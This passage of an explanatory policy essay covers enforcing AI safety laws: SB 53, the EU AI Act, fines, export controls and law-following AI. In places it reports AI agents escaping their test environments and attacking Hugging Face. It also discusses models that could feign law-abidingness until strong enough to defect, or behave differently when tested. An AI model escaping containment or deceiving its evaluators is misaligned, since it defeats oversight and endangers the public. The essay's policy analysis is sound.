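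The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems, according to the comptroller's December 2025 report. These are not proven violations, and several may concern the same company, but the gap is strong evidence that the department's review was inadequate. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools.

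Like the New York law, SB 53 leaves outsiders unsure which developers it covers. On 26 January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The San Francisco Public Press had counted five companies. Anthropic was not on LawAI's list but had already published a compliance framework by then. It may have trained a model above the threshold without saying so, planned to train one, or complied voluntarily. If a company publishes nothing, its critics can't easily tell whether it is breaking the law or exempt from it.

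A confidential registry like the one Hadfield proposed would solve much of this problem cheaply if every large AI company had to report how much computation its biggest training run used. A company without a framework would then clearly be in violation.

### Voluntary promises and the AI Act

Companies' record on voluntary promises is also hard to judge. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored 16 companies on eight promises that the Biden administration first obtained in 2023, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

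Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they had disclosed, so a zero means that a company showed no public evidence of keeping its promise. The company might still have excellent security and keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. A promise to publish something is much easier to check. When xAI released Grok 4 without the test results it had committed to sharing, anyone could see that they were missing.

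The EU AI Act has left few public traces so far. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face's public pages, covering material up to early September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Of more than 4.2 million description pages, 1,394 mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000.

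This is very weak evidence of how many developers obey the Act. Most of what people share on the site is probably outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models, open-source developers have a partial exemption, and companies may keep their legal documents elsewhere. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that silence doesn't imply a violation. The mentions they found are more informative. Most were a sentence or two claiming compliance or passing responsibility to users, with little explanation of how the developer had complied. One developer claimed an exemption because its model used less than 10²³ FLOP, a threshold from the Commission's non-binding guidelines that isn't in the Act's definition.

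The site's users did little to help find violations either. They alleged violations in only 15 of more than a million discussions, and one person had started ten of those. Other users reported that person for spam in three cases. A regulator that hopes the public will do its monitoring should expect a few serious complaints among many unhelpful ones.

### Whether anyone is complying with SB 53

The best-documented allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that its chief executive said was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework required special safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and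 that OpenAI had released the model without them. SB 53 makes a large developer's framework binding, so such a release would violate the law.

According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgment.

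The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the framework means. OpenAI explained its interpretation in a safety report published with the model, which is late for a rule meant to govern the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of completing tasks independently. That makes OpenAI's judgment about the new model look doubtful, but it doesn't settle what the framework required. The attack on Hugging Face that July doesn't either, because it involved different models.

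The case shows that published documents can help outsiders detect a possible breach. The Midas Project needed both the framework and the safety report to make its comparison, but it had no power to take the matter further. The allegation remains unproven. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so nobody outside the government knows whether anyone has examined the allegation.

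Six months later the state legislature knew little more. At the hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that examined the bill, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. She was describing a lack of information after seven months of the law, though some reports treat her remark as an accusation. No breach of SB 53 has been publicly proven, but breaches may have gone unnoticed. The state's first yearly summary, due in 2027, will cover safety incidents, not whether developers are following their frameworks.

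## Penalties and other means of enforcement

Proving that a developer broke the law achieves little if the punishment costs less than the offence earned. The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning in 1968, in a model that treats an offender as someone who compares costs with benefits. A fine deters when

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that officials catch and fine the offender, F is the fine, and G is the gain from breaking the law. A one-in-five chance of a $10 million fine is an expected loss of $2 million. That would deter a company that stood to gain $1 million but not one that stood to gain $3 million.

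### What the fines amount to

California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny's summary, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). New York's maximum for a first violation is also $1 million, The Paypers reported. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

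A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $95,000 a minute, so California's maximum penalty equals roughly ten minutes of its revenue. The EU's 3% penalty would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days of revenue.

If safety tests would delay this developer's next model by a week, skipping them might be worth a week's revenue, about $0.96 billion. The EU fine would then deter the company only if the probability of punishment, p, exceeded 0.96 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.64. California's fine would not deter it even if punishment were certain. These results depend heavily on the assumed gain.

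| Gain from breaking the rule | In dollars | Chance of punishment needed, California ($1 million) | Chance of punishment needed, EU ($1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour's revenue | $5.7 million | No chance is high enough | 0.4% |
| One day's revenue | $137 million | No chance is high enough | 9% |
| One week's revenue | $0.96 billion | No chance is high enough | 64% |
| Two weeks' revenue | $1.92 billion | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

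Most week-long delays would probably cost a company less than a week's revenue, since customers would keep paying for the old model. If a delay cost a fifth of a week's revenue, about a 13% chance of the EU fine would be enough to deter the company. But a company that expected to win customers for years by releasing first might value the week at far more than $0.96 billion.

The fine in the formula is the one the company expects, which may be well below the maximum and may come late. If the Commission took three years to impose the full $1.5 billion, and the company discounted future costs by 15% a year, the fine would be worth $0.99 billion to it today. The chance of punishment would then have to be about 97%. If the company's sales were rising fast, a fine based on turnover would rise too, which would offset some of the effect of the delay.

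California's fines can also add up, because the limit applies to each violation. A hundred violations could cost this developer $100 million, which is still less than a day of its revenue. O'Melveny describes the fines as applying to large frontier developers. A laboratory with little revenue must also report critical safety incidents, but it apparently faces no fine under SB 53 if it fails to report them.

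Becker's formula suggests that regulators can cheaply make up for poor detection by raising the fine. If they had only a 10% chance of catching the week-long shortcut, a fine of $9.6 billion, about 19% of the developer's annual revenue, would be enough. The AI Act already allows fines of up to 7% of turnover for banned uses of AI, so a large percentage is conceivable. California's legislature instead cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, although neither amount would matter much to a company of this size.

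### Harm larger than the company

No fine or damages award can take more than a company owns. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. Because of it, a $500 billion company might refuse to spend $20 billion on a safeguard against a 1% chance of $10 trillion in damage. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) lists the problem among several reasons not to rely on punishment after the fact. It also notes that deception by AI agents may make violations hard to detect, that victims may struggle to prove what caused their injuries, and that governments have various immunities from lawsuits.

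A company can also make the problem worse on purpose by putting its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, so that victims who sue can collect little. Courts sometimes hold the parent company responsible, but American courts do so reluctantly.

Legislators can avoid part of the difficulty by punishing carelessness without waiting for harm. The penalty then has to exceed only the cost of taking care, not the cost of a catastrophe. But ordinary fines may be too small even for this. A $1.5 billion fine, even if certain, would not deter a company that could save $20 billion by leaving out a safeguard.

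### The advantage of disobeying first

The gain from breaking a rule also depends on whether competitors obey it. If five developers must each spend four weeks on tests and four of them comply, the fifth gets a four-week lead by skipping the tests, but if all five skip them, nobody gets a lead. Companies may therefore be more tempted to break a law when most of their competitors obey it.

Kaushal and Nolan made a version of this argument when they warned that projects that skirt regulation would have a speed advantage. In Brookings' *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, they added that regulation would be a very bad tradeoff if the first AI to surpass people dominated everything after it. They thought regulation would be easy to avoid, because AI projects seemed to need "only computers, electricity, engineers and caffeine". They guessed that dozens of secret projects already existed and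 noted that investors had backed companies in legal grey areas before.

The leading developers no longer resemble a hidden team with laptops. The argument also holds only if complying with the law takes a lot of time. Publishing a safety framework takes some lawyers and engineers a few weeks and need not delay a training run, whereas a six-month pause would give a large advantage to anyone who ignored it.

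Kaushal and Nolan preferred to reward good behaviour. Governments would fund projects that met tests of safety and benefit, and the reward would have to be far greater than what a team gave up by applying. This seemed more feasible in 2015 than it does now. If a week's delay costs a developer $0.96 billion, a grant covering a month's delay would be about $4 billion, and the government would have to offer a similar amount to each of the developer's rivals.

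### When telling the truth costs more than a fine

Another California AI law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer may rationally choose to break this law, because an honest summary could help authors or data-protection authorities bring a much more expensive case against the company.

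The formula then has an extra term for the legal cost of obeying. If an honest summary raises the chance of losing a $1 billion copyright case by one percentage point, obeying the law costs the developer an expected $10 million. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, so the state would probably have to use its Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. At the maximum penalty, officials would have to prove more than 4,000 violations to make honesty cheaper for the developer.

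Shen and colleagues' comparison of the $2,500 penalty with the EU's 3% of turnover makes California look weaker than it is, because courts there can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each violation. The attorney general is using the same law against OpenAI, so his case could in principle cost the company much more than a few breaches of SB 53 would. It is harder to count many violations when a company fails to post a summary on its website than when it sends a misleading brochure to thousands of doctors.

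Private lawsuits won't supply the enforcement that AB 2013 lacks. A musician who sued under the law would have to show that the developer's failure to disclose caused a financial loss, separate from any loss caused by the training itself. Even a musician who won could obtain only a court order or the return of money, so copyright law offers a better reward for the same effort.

Shen and colleagues' comparison with food labels suggests that disclosure laws can weaken over time even when agencies are responsible for enforcing them. American officials found in 1994 that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. They later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

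SB 53 partly avoids the problem by keeping incident reports confidential, so a victim's lawyer cannot simply request them. Legislators could go further and forbid using the reports as evidence in lawsuits. American law already protects some accident investigations this way. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a plane crash are not admissible in a claim for damages. Protecting incident reports would encourage candour, but it would also make it harder for injured people to prove their case, unless they could get the underlying facts another way.

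### Stronger tools

Governments have several measures that hurt a company more than a fine, the most obvious of which is to stop it from selling. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the European market. If the $50 billion developer earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, exclusion would cost it about $27 million a day, and its losses would exceed the maximum fine after 55 days. Exclusion also lasts until the company complies, so the company can't pay once and carry on. But exclusion would also harm European customers, and a regulator may hesitate to cut off a system that hospitals and businesses use every day.

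Courts can issue injunctions, which order a company to do something or to stop doing something. A company that defies an injunction is in contempt of court, and an American judge can then fine it for every day of defiance or jail the people responsible. Injunctions are a good way to stop a developer that keeps running dangerous tests, but the judge must first understand what to forbid. An order to "test safely" would have the same problems as a vague statute.

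Personal liability penalizes the executive who approved a violation. Shareholders pay a company's fine, and the executive may already have collected a bonus for releasing a system early. Since 2002, the heads of American public companies have had to certify their financial reports personally, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. An AI law could require executives to certify safety reports in the same way. This would give them a good reason to ask questions before signing, but also to keep the report as vague as possible, so personal liability works best when the law specifies what the report must contain.

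Compulsory insurance might give insurers a reason to check on developers. Higher premiums for careless developers would give them an incentive to improve before anything went wrong. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records some scepticism about this. Insurance promotes safety only if insurers can price the risk accurately or help to reduce it, and cyber insurance seems not to have done much for computer security. An insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a careless one will charge both the same, so neither gains anything by taking care. The worst accidents would bankrupt insurers as well as developers.

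### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Export controls are a less obvious tool, but they can be powerful. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order suspending all access by foreign nationals to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said it would have to disable both models abruptly for every customer to be sure of complying.

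The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would start to restore access the next day. The government had imposed the restrictions out of concern about cybersecurity, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department ended the controls after reviewing national security concerns.

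Anthropic did more than the order literally required, which counts against the view that AI companies will evade whatever governments write. Individuals who wilfully break American export controls face up to 20 years in prison, and the government can bar a company from exporting at all. These penalties explain Anthropic's conduct better than the maximum criminal fine, which is $1 million per violation, the same as under SB 53. Detection was also close to certain, because any foreign customer could have shown that the models still worked.

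The episode is only one case, and it was an easy one for the government because the order concerned products on public sale, came from the company's home government, and lasted 18 days. A ten-year ban on secret research would be much harder to obey. A company might switch off a public model on the day the order arrived and still be tempted to continue a training run that nobody outside could see.

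The order also shows how a strong enforcement power can become arbitrary. Congress exempted most decisions under the export-control statute from the usual rules on public consultation and court review. No law specified in advance what a model had to be able to do before the government could force its withdrawal, or what the developer had to show before releasing it again. Lawfare's October analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Officials may have had excellent reasons in June, but the same power would let a government punish a company for its politics and claim that the reason was secret.

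Predictable enforcement matters for safety as well as fairness. A developer can prepare for tests if it knows which ones it must pass. If it expects the government to act unpredictably, it will learn to stay on good terms with officials instead, and it may tell them less about what its models can do.

### Reasons to obey other than fear

Most people don't steal even when they could get away with it, so fear of punishment can't fully explain why people obey the law. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and about half of them again a year later. He asked how often they committed offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, how likely they thought they were to get caught, and whether they felt they ought to obey the authorities. People's sense of obligation predicted their behaviour better than their estimate of the risk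 did. That sense depended strongly on whether they thought the police and courts used fair procedures, even when a decision had gone against them.

Tyler's findings from Chicago may not apply to companies that train AI models. Tyler relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour, and the offences were mostly minor, such as littering. A company also has duties to investors that an individual driver does not, and it can replace a manager whose moral choices cost it money.

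Still, companies act through people, and AI developers depend on a small number of researchers who can easily find work elsewhere. These researchers are more likely to follow a rule when no inspector is present, and to object when a manager tells them to break it, if they think the rule is sensible. They may help the company get around a rule they think politicians wrote to punish a rival. Leading companies published safety frameworks before any law required them to, although they were also trying to influence the laws that followed.

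Tyler's findings suggest that legislators should explain their rules, apply them equally and let companies appeal. The June order did badly by that measure, even though Anthropic obeyed it. SB 53 probably does better, since lawmakers debated it in public and developers had a say. However, lawmakers can hear developers out without giving them what they want, and companies can accept a law because it requires almost nothing of them.

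### Laws that AI systems would want to keep

Fines and prison are meant to deter people, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no money to lose and no career to protect. The workshop proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an AI agent built only to carry out its user's wishes lacks many of the usual reasons to obey the law, such as fear of prison, the unpleasantness of a lawsuit and a personal sense of right and wrong. Punishing the developer can still help, but only if the developer can control what its agents do.

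The economist Robin Hanson, in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), proposed giving capable machines their own reasons to obey the law. He compared the future to choosing a country to retire to. A retired person with few useful skills would worry less about whether the locals shared their values than about whether they respected property. Humans, he argued, should likewise care less about what AI systems want than about whether both sides can accept the same law for settling disputes. If the machines also used that law among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their savings while the machines did the work.

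In a later post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson explained why far more powerful beings might keep such a bargain. Older generations would pay younger ones, including machines, under contracts for retirement and inheritance. Once courts had enforced these contracts for long enough, the machines would hesitate to break them, because doing so might weaken the other contracts they relied on. He conceded that this might not always work, but thought it easier than proving that an AI system, and every system it went on to build, would always have good values.

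*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post by a sceptic whom Hanson partly persuaded, restates the question in economic terms. Machines would presumably take a human's property if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded whatever the human could produce with it. Hanson argues that this cost includes the potentially enormous damage to the whole legal system.

Sotala and Yampolskiy were not convinced. If humans had almost no power, they argued, machines might have no reason to keep them around, even as trading partners. They cited the working horses of Britain, whose numbers fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million in 1924 as engines replaced them. A horse could always have found work at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for its feed.

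Machines could also harm people without breaking the law, by talking them into a series of bad bargains or selling them something addictive until they had nothing left. The law itself can also change. A reader who replied to Hanson's later post imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal, and asked on what basis ten billion humans could object.

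History also provides evidence against the idea that breaking some contracts endangers them all. The United States broke many treaties with Native American nations while its courts kept enforcing contracts between settlers. Powerful groups can often limit whose rights they respect, and machines could easily tell humans from other machines.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's most serious objection is that humans would need AI systems to enforce the law. Some AI systems might never accept the bargain, or might pretend to accept it until they were strong enough to break it. Humans could not restrain them, so other AI systems would have to do it, and those would need to be reliably on the side of the law. Hanson's plan would therefore depend on solving the problem it was supposed to make less important. It would also work only if AI improved slowly enough for courts and customs to adjust.

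### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal orders, and to refuse illegal means of carrying out legal ones. An agent told to raise a company's profits would not blackmail a competitor, even if its owner would welcome it. The researchers call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". The law would place duties directly on the agents, without giving them the rights of a person. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), Spanish law offers a precedent in its entities without legal personality.

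Earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Current models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, which makes the proposal much more practical. The proposal also has an advantage over teaching machines ethics, because elected legislatures make the law and courts settle disputes about it, whereas a company's employees would decide which moral values to teach its models.

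O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about what to require of AI agents that work for governments. They would require tests before such agents started work. A human official may refuse an unlawful order out of conscience or fear of prosecution, but a government staffed by obedient agents would lose that protection. They are unsure what to require of private companies, because an approval system could restrict innovation and personal liberty.

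The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to make an AI agent reliably follow any set of instructions, including the law. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that agents may break the law even when both the developer and the user want them to obey. Hernandez Delgado goes further, arguing that research on AI alignment undermines the assumption that developers can build in lasting obedience to the law. An agent that recognised a test could also obey the law during the test and ignore it afterwards.

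Even an agent fully willing to obey the law would often be unsure what the law requires. It could try to predict how a court would rule, but it would have to exclude some ways of influencing the ruling, because an agent that planned to bribe the judge might correctly predict that it would win. Many laws also depend on what someone intended or knew, and it is unclear how to apply those words to a machine.

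Strict obedience by AI agents could also cause problems. Legislators write some laws expecting that they won't be fully enforced, and most drivers would be annoyed by a car that never went even one mile an hour over the speed limit. The workshop proceedings cite European privacy law, where automatic compliance could give force to rules that officials seldom apply. If millions of agents followed the courts, one judge's unusual ruling could change their behaviour overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of judges picked at random from around the country should hear such cases first.

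Someone would still have to make developers do this work. A company that found law-following agents slower or less profitable would weigh a fine against the gain, as with any other rule. The 2025 article therefore proposes penalties that don't require a prosecutor. Courts could let people cancel contracts that a lawless agent had tricked them into. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked a certificate of good behaviour, and chips could be designed not to run uncertified agents. A developer without the certificate would lose business straight away, though the certificate would be only as reliable as the test behind it.

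## Developers and models beyond a lawmaker's territory

A government can enforce fines, injunctions and certification requirements against a foreign developer only if it has some hold over the developer's money, staff, sales or supplies. International law generally lets a state make rules about foreign conduct that seriously affects people at home, but the state's officials can't search an office or arrest anyone in another country without that country's permission. Courts also usually refuse to collect another country's fines.

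| What the developer has in the country | What the government can do | How the developer might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Offices and bank accounts | Search the offices and collect fines | Register elsewhere and keep little money there |
| Staff | Question or prosecute them | Hire abroad, if the best researchers will move |
| Data centres | Inspect them or switch them off | Rent computing power in another country |
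| Customers | Block sales | Give up the market, or give the model away |
| Suppliers | Forbid them to sell chips or cloud services | Smuggle chips, rent them abroad or use local ones |

A government can usually regulate a foreign developer most reliably through the developer's customers in its territory, because they stay there even if the developer moves its headquarters. Suppliers are just as important for the few countries that have ones developers depend on. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, but they rely on American designs and tools, so US export rules can apply to the chips anywhere in the world.

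A developer that gives its model away has less to lose from being shut out of a country. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores that week, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

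### A project spread over four continents

Scherer worried about projects spread across many countries, which he called the diffuseness problem. In Danaher's example for IEET, researchers in America, Europe, Asia and Africa build an AI program together without forming any organisation that the law would recognise, and they could use being spread out to evade regulation. Danaher thought this was one of the most serious problems Scherer raised, because solving it seems to require global coordination, and he drew no encouragement from the record on climate change and nuclear weapons.

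Each government could still regulate its own residents, but it might see nothing worth regulating. For example, a programmer in Nairobi might improve a data-cleaning tool and a colleague in Berlin might test it, without either doing anything alarming.

Computing power is much harder to spread out. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on machines on three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or about 1/1,700 of California's threshold. Methods for training over ordinary internet connections are improving, but for now a diffuse project would probably have to rent tens of thousands of chips in a few large data centres to reach the frontier. The countries with those data centres could then stop the project if they wanted to.

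### Arbitrage and the Brussels effect

Some countries might not want to regulate strong AI strictly. Developers could then move their work, or only the riskiest part of it, to wherever the rules are weakest, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described the opposite tendency and named it the Brussels effect. A company may follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere if that market is too valuable to leave and making one product is cheaper than making two.

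The outcome probably depends on what the law requires. Suppose the developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns a fifth of that in Europe, and European law requires $200 million of safety tests on each new model. The company would be unlikely to give up $10 billion a year to avoid the tests. Because it trains one model for the whole world, Americans would get a tested model too. But if the law required a six-month wait before release, the company could sell the new model in America right away and leave Europeans with the old one.

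Duties that apply to training should spread abroad more easily than restrictions on sale or use. A ban on training strong AI probably wouldn't spread, though, because a developer might expect strong AI to be worth more than the whole European market.

The EU AI Act reaches foreign developers mainly through their European customers. Its scope clause, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. It also quotes a lawyer, Elisabetta Righini, as saying that refusing a request for information is enough on its own for a fine. This matters when a developer keeps most of its records in California.

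### Which developers signed the European Code

The voluntary Code of Practice offers some evidence of a Brussels effect. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 initial signatories. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed 21, but the large developers remained, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the most important one for strong AI, and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

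Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list of signatories. The Act still applies to any model these companies place on the European market, but they have to show compliance another way. The Commission can put pressure on Meta because Meta has a large European business, but it has much less leverage over a Chinese developer that earns little in Europe.

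Signing the EU code of practice is only weak evidence that a company changed what it does. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, so they had reasons to sign even if they planned to change nothing. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

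*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose about their models. Signatories of the Code did slightly better than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Mistral, a French signatory, lost 37 points. Some of the fall may reflect changes to the questions and to the companies scored. The index also counts only public information, whereas the Code's safety chapter mostly requires reports to regulators.

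Companies have withheld products from Europe in a few cases. Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 bar European companies from using the models that process images, although Europeans may use other firms' products that contain them. Meta had complained about unpredictable European regulation, but its main dispute was over privacy law and the use of Europeans' data for training. The case is therefore better evidence of regulatory arbitrage in general than of companies avoiding the AI Act in particular.

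European officials also struggled to get access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its new models, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would secure access, if necessary, once its powers began in August 2026. Anthropic agreed to share the model in June. The approaching deadline may have helped, but one case isn't enough to show that it did.

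A foreign developer's own government may also protect it. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law. Such threats could make the Commission hesitate to bring even a good case against an American AI company.

### The European investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the agents that had escaped from their tests. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). More than 30 companies, including these two, received requests for information, partly about whether they run models in environments that the models can't break out of.

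Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies, and it has not found that either broke the law.

Both companies sell in Europe, so the Commission can easily reach them. The Act exempts research and testing until a model is on the market or in service, and the dispute is about whether that exemption covers what the companies did. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks it clearly does. In Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes.

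The Commission has given three answers, which don't fit together very well:

- It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duty to assess and reduce severe risks applies from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.
- It told the news service MLex (2026) that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, depending on the case.
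- An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the European market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The official's answer is the most sensible policy, but the exemption doesn't mention escapes. It does exclude "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data outside the laboratory. But nobody intended the agents to attack Hugging Face.

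Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act can cover a system that a company uses only internally, unless the company developed it solely for scientific research. But the Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to a provider's "own use in the Union", so this argument does little to bring a test that an American company runs in the United States under the Act. Pistillo also thinks that research and testing before internal use arguably fall outside the Act.

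The Commission's best argument probably concerns the duty to assess risks, at least for a model that the company also sells in Europe. Signatories of the Code promised to assess risks before and after release, so the Commission could treat an escape as evidence of a poor risk assessment without calling the escape a product launch.

The Commission may already have taken a position on the exemption. Soares reports that OpenAI's models escaped in May and reached RubyGems, a public software library, and that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI's failure to submit a report the Act required about the escape. If the Act required that report, the exemption can't cover every accident in testing.

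Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging each incident separately was "not enough for legal certainty". He thought legislators would need to update the Act if the exemption covered escapes. Even Scannell says the Act's drafters never imagined escapes. A short amendment could apply the Act to any test that affects people or computers in the EU, wherever the test began.

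Lawyers also disagree about what the Commission could do if it won. Scannell told MLex that the Commission couldn't restrict a model in the European market, while Soares reports that it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. These views are closer than they sound, because the Commission makes a request and can fine a provider that refuses. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a company could also say it had shut down the offending model and switched to another.

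Much of the evidence is in another country, so the European Commission needs people to provide some of it. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel it has set up for people who work with AI providers to report violations. An engineer in San Francisco could presumably use the channel, but European law may not protect them from being fired.

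### State laws and the federal government

American states also regulate companies based elsewhere. A state can usually set rules for products sold within its borders, even if the rules change how companies work in other states. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, although almost all the pork sold in California came from outside the state.

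Congress can override state laws, and some members have tried to do so with state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on those laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome.

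Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill in June 2026 that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the override covers laws related to AI development. That would probably include the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

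The best argument for a federal override of state AI laws is that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so California's legislators can affect a product used by people in Ohio who can't vote them out. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and power over exports, which matter more for strong AI than for most things that states regulate. Complying with fifty different laws could also be expensive, especially if they define the same terms differently.

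The best argument against federal preemption of state AI laws is that Congress might remove the only binding American rules on frontier safety before it has a working replacement. The cost of complying with several frontier laws also looks small so far. New York gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives them 15 days, so a company that meets New York's deadline will usually meet California's.

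The choice therefore depends heavily on what Congress offers in exchange. The Obernolte-Trahan draft might have increased supervision of the largest developers, because it would have introduced nationwide the audits that California's legislature dropped from SB 53, while a freeze with nothing in return would reduce supervision.

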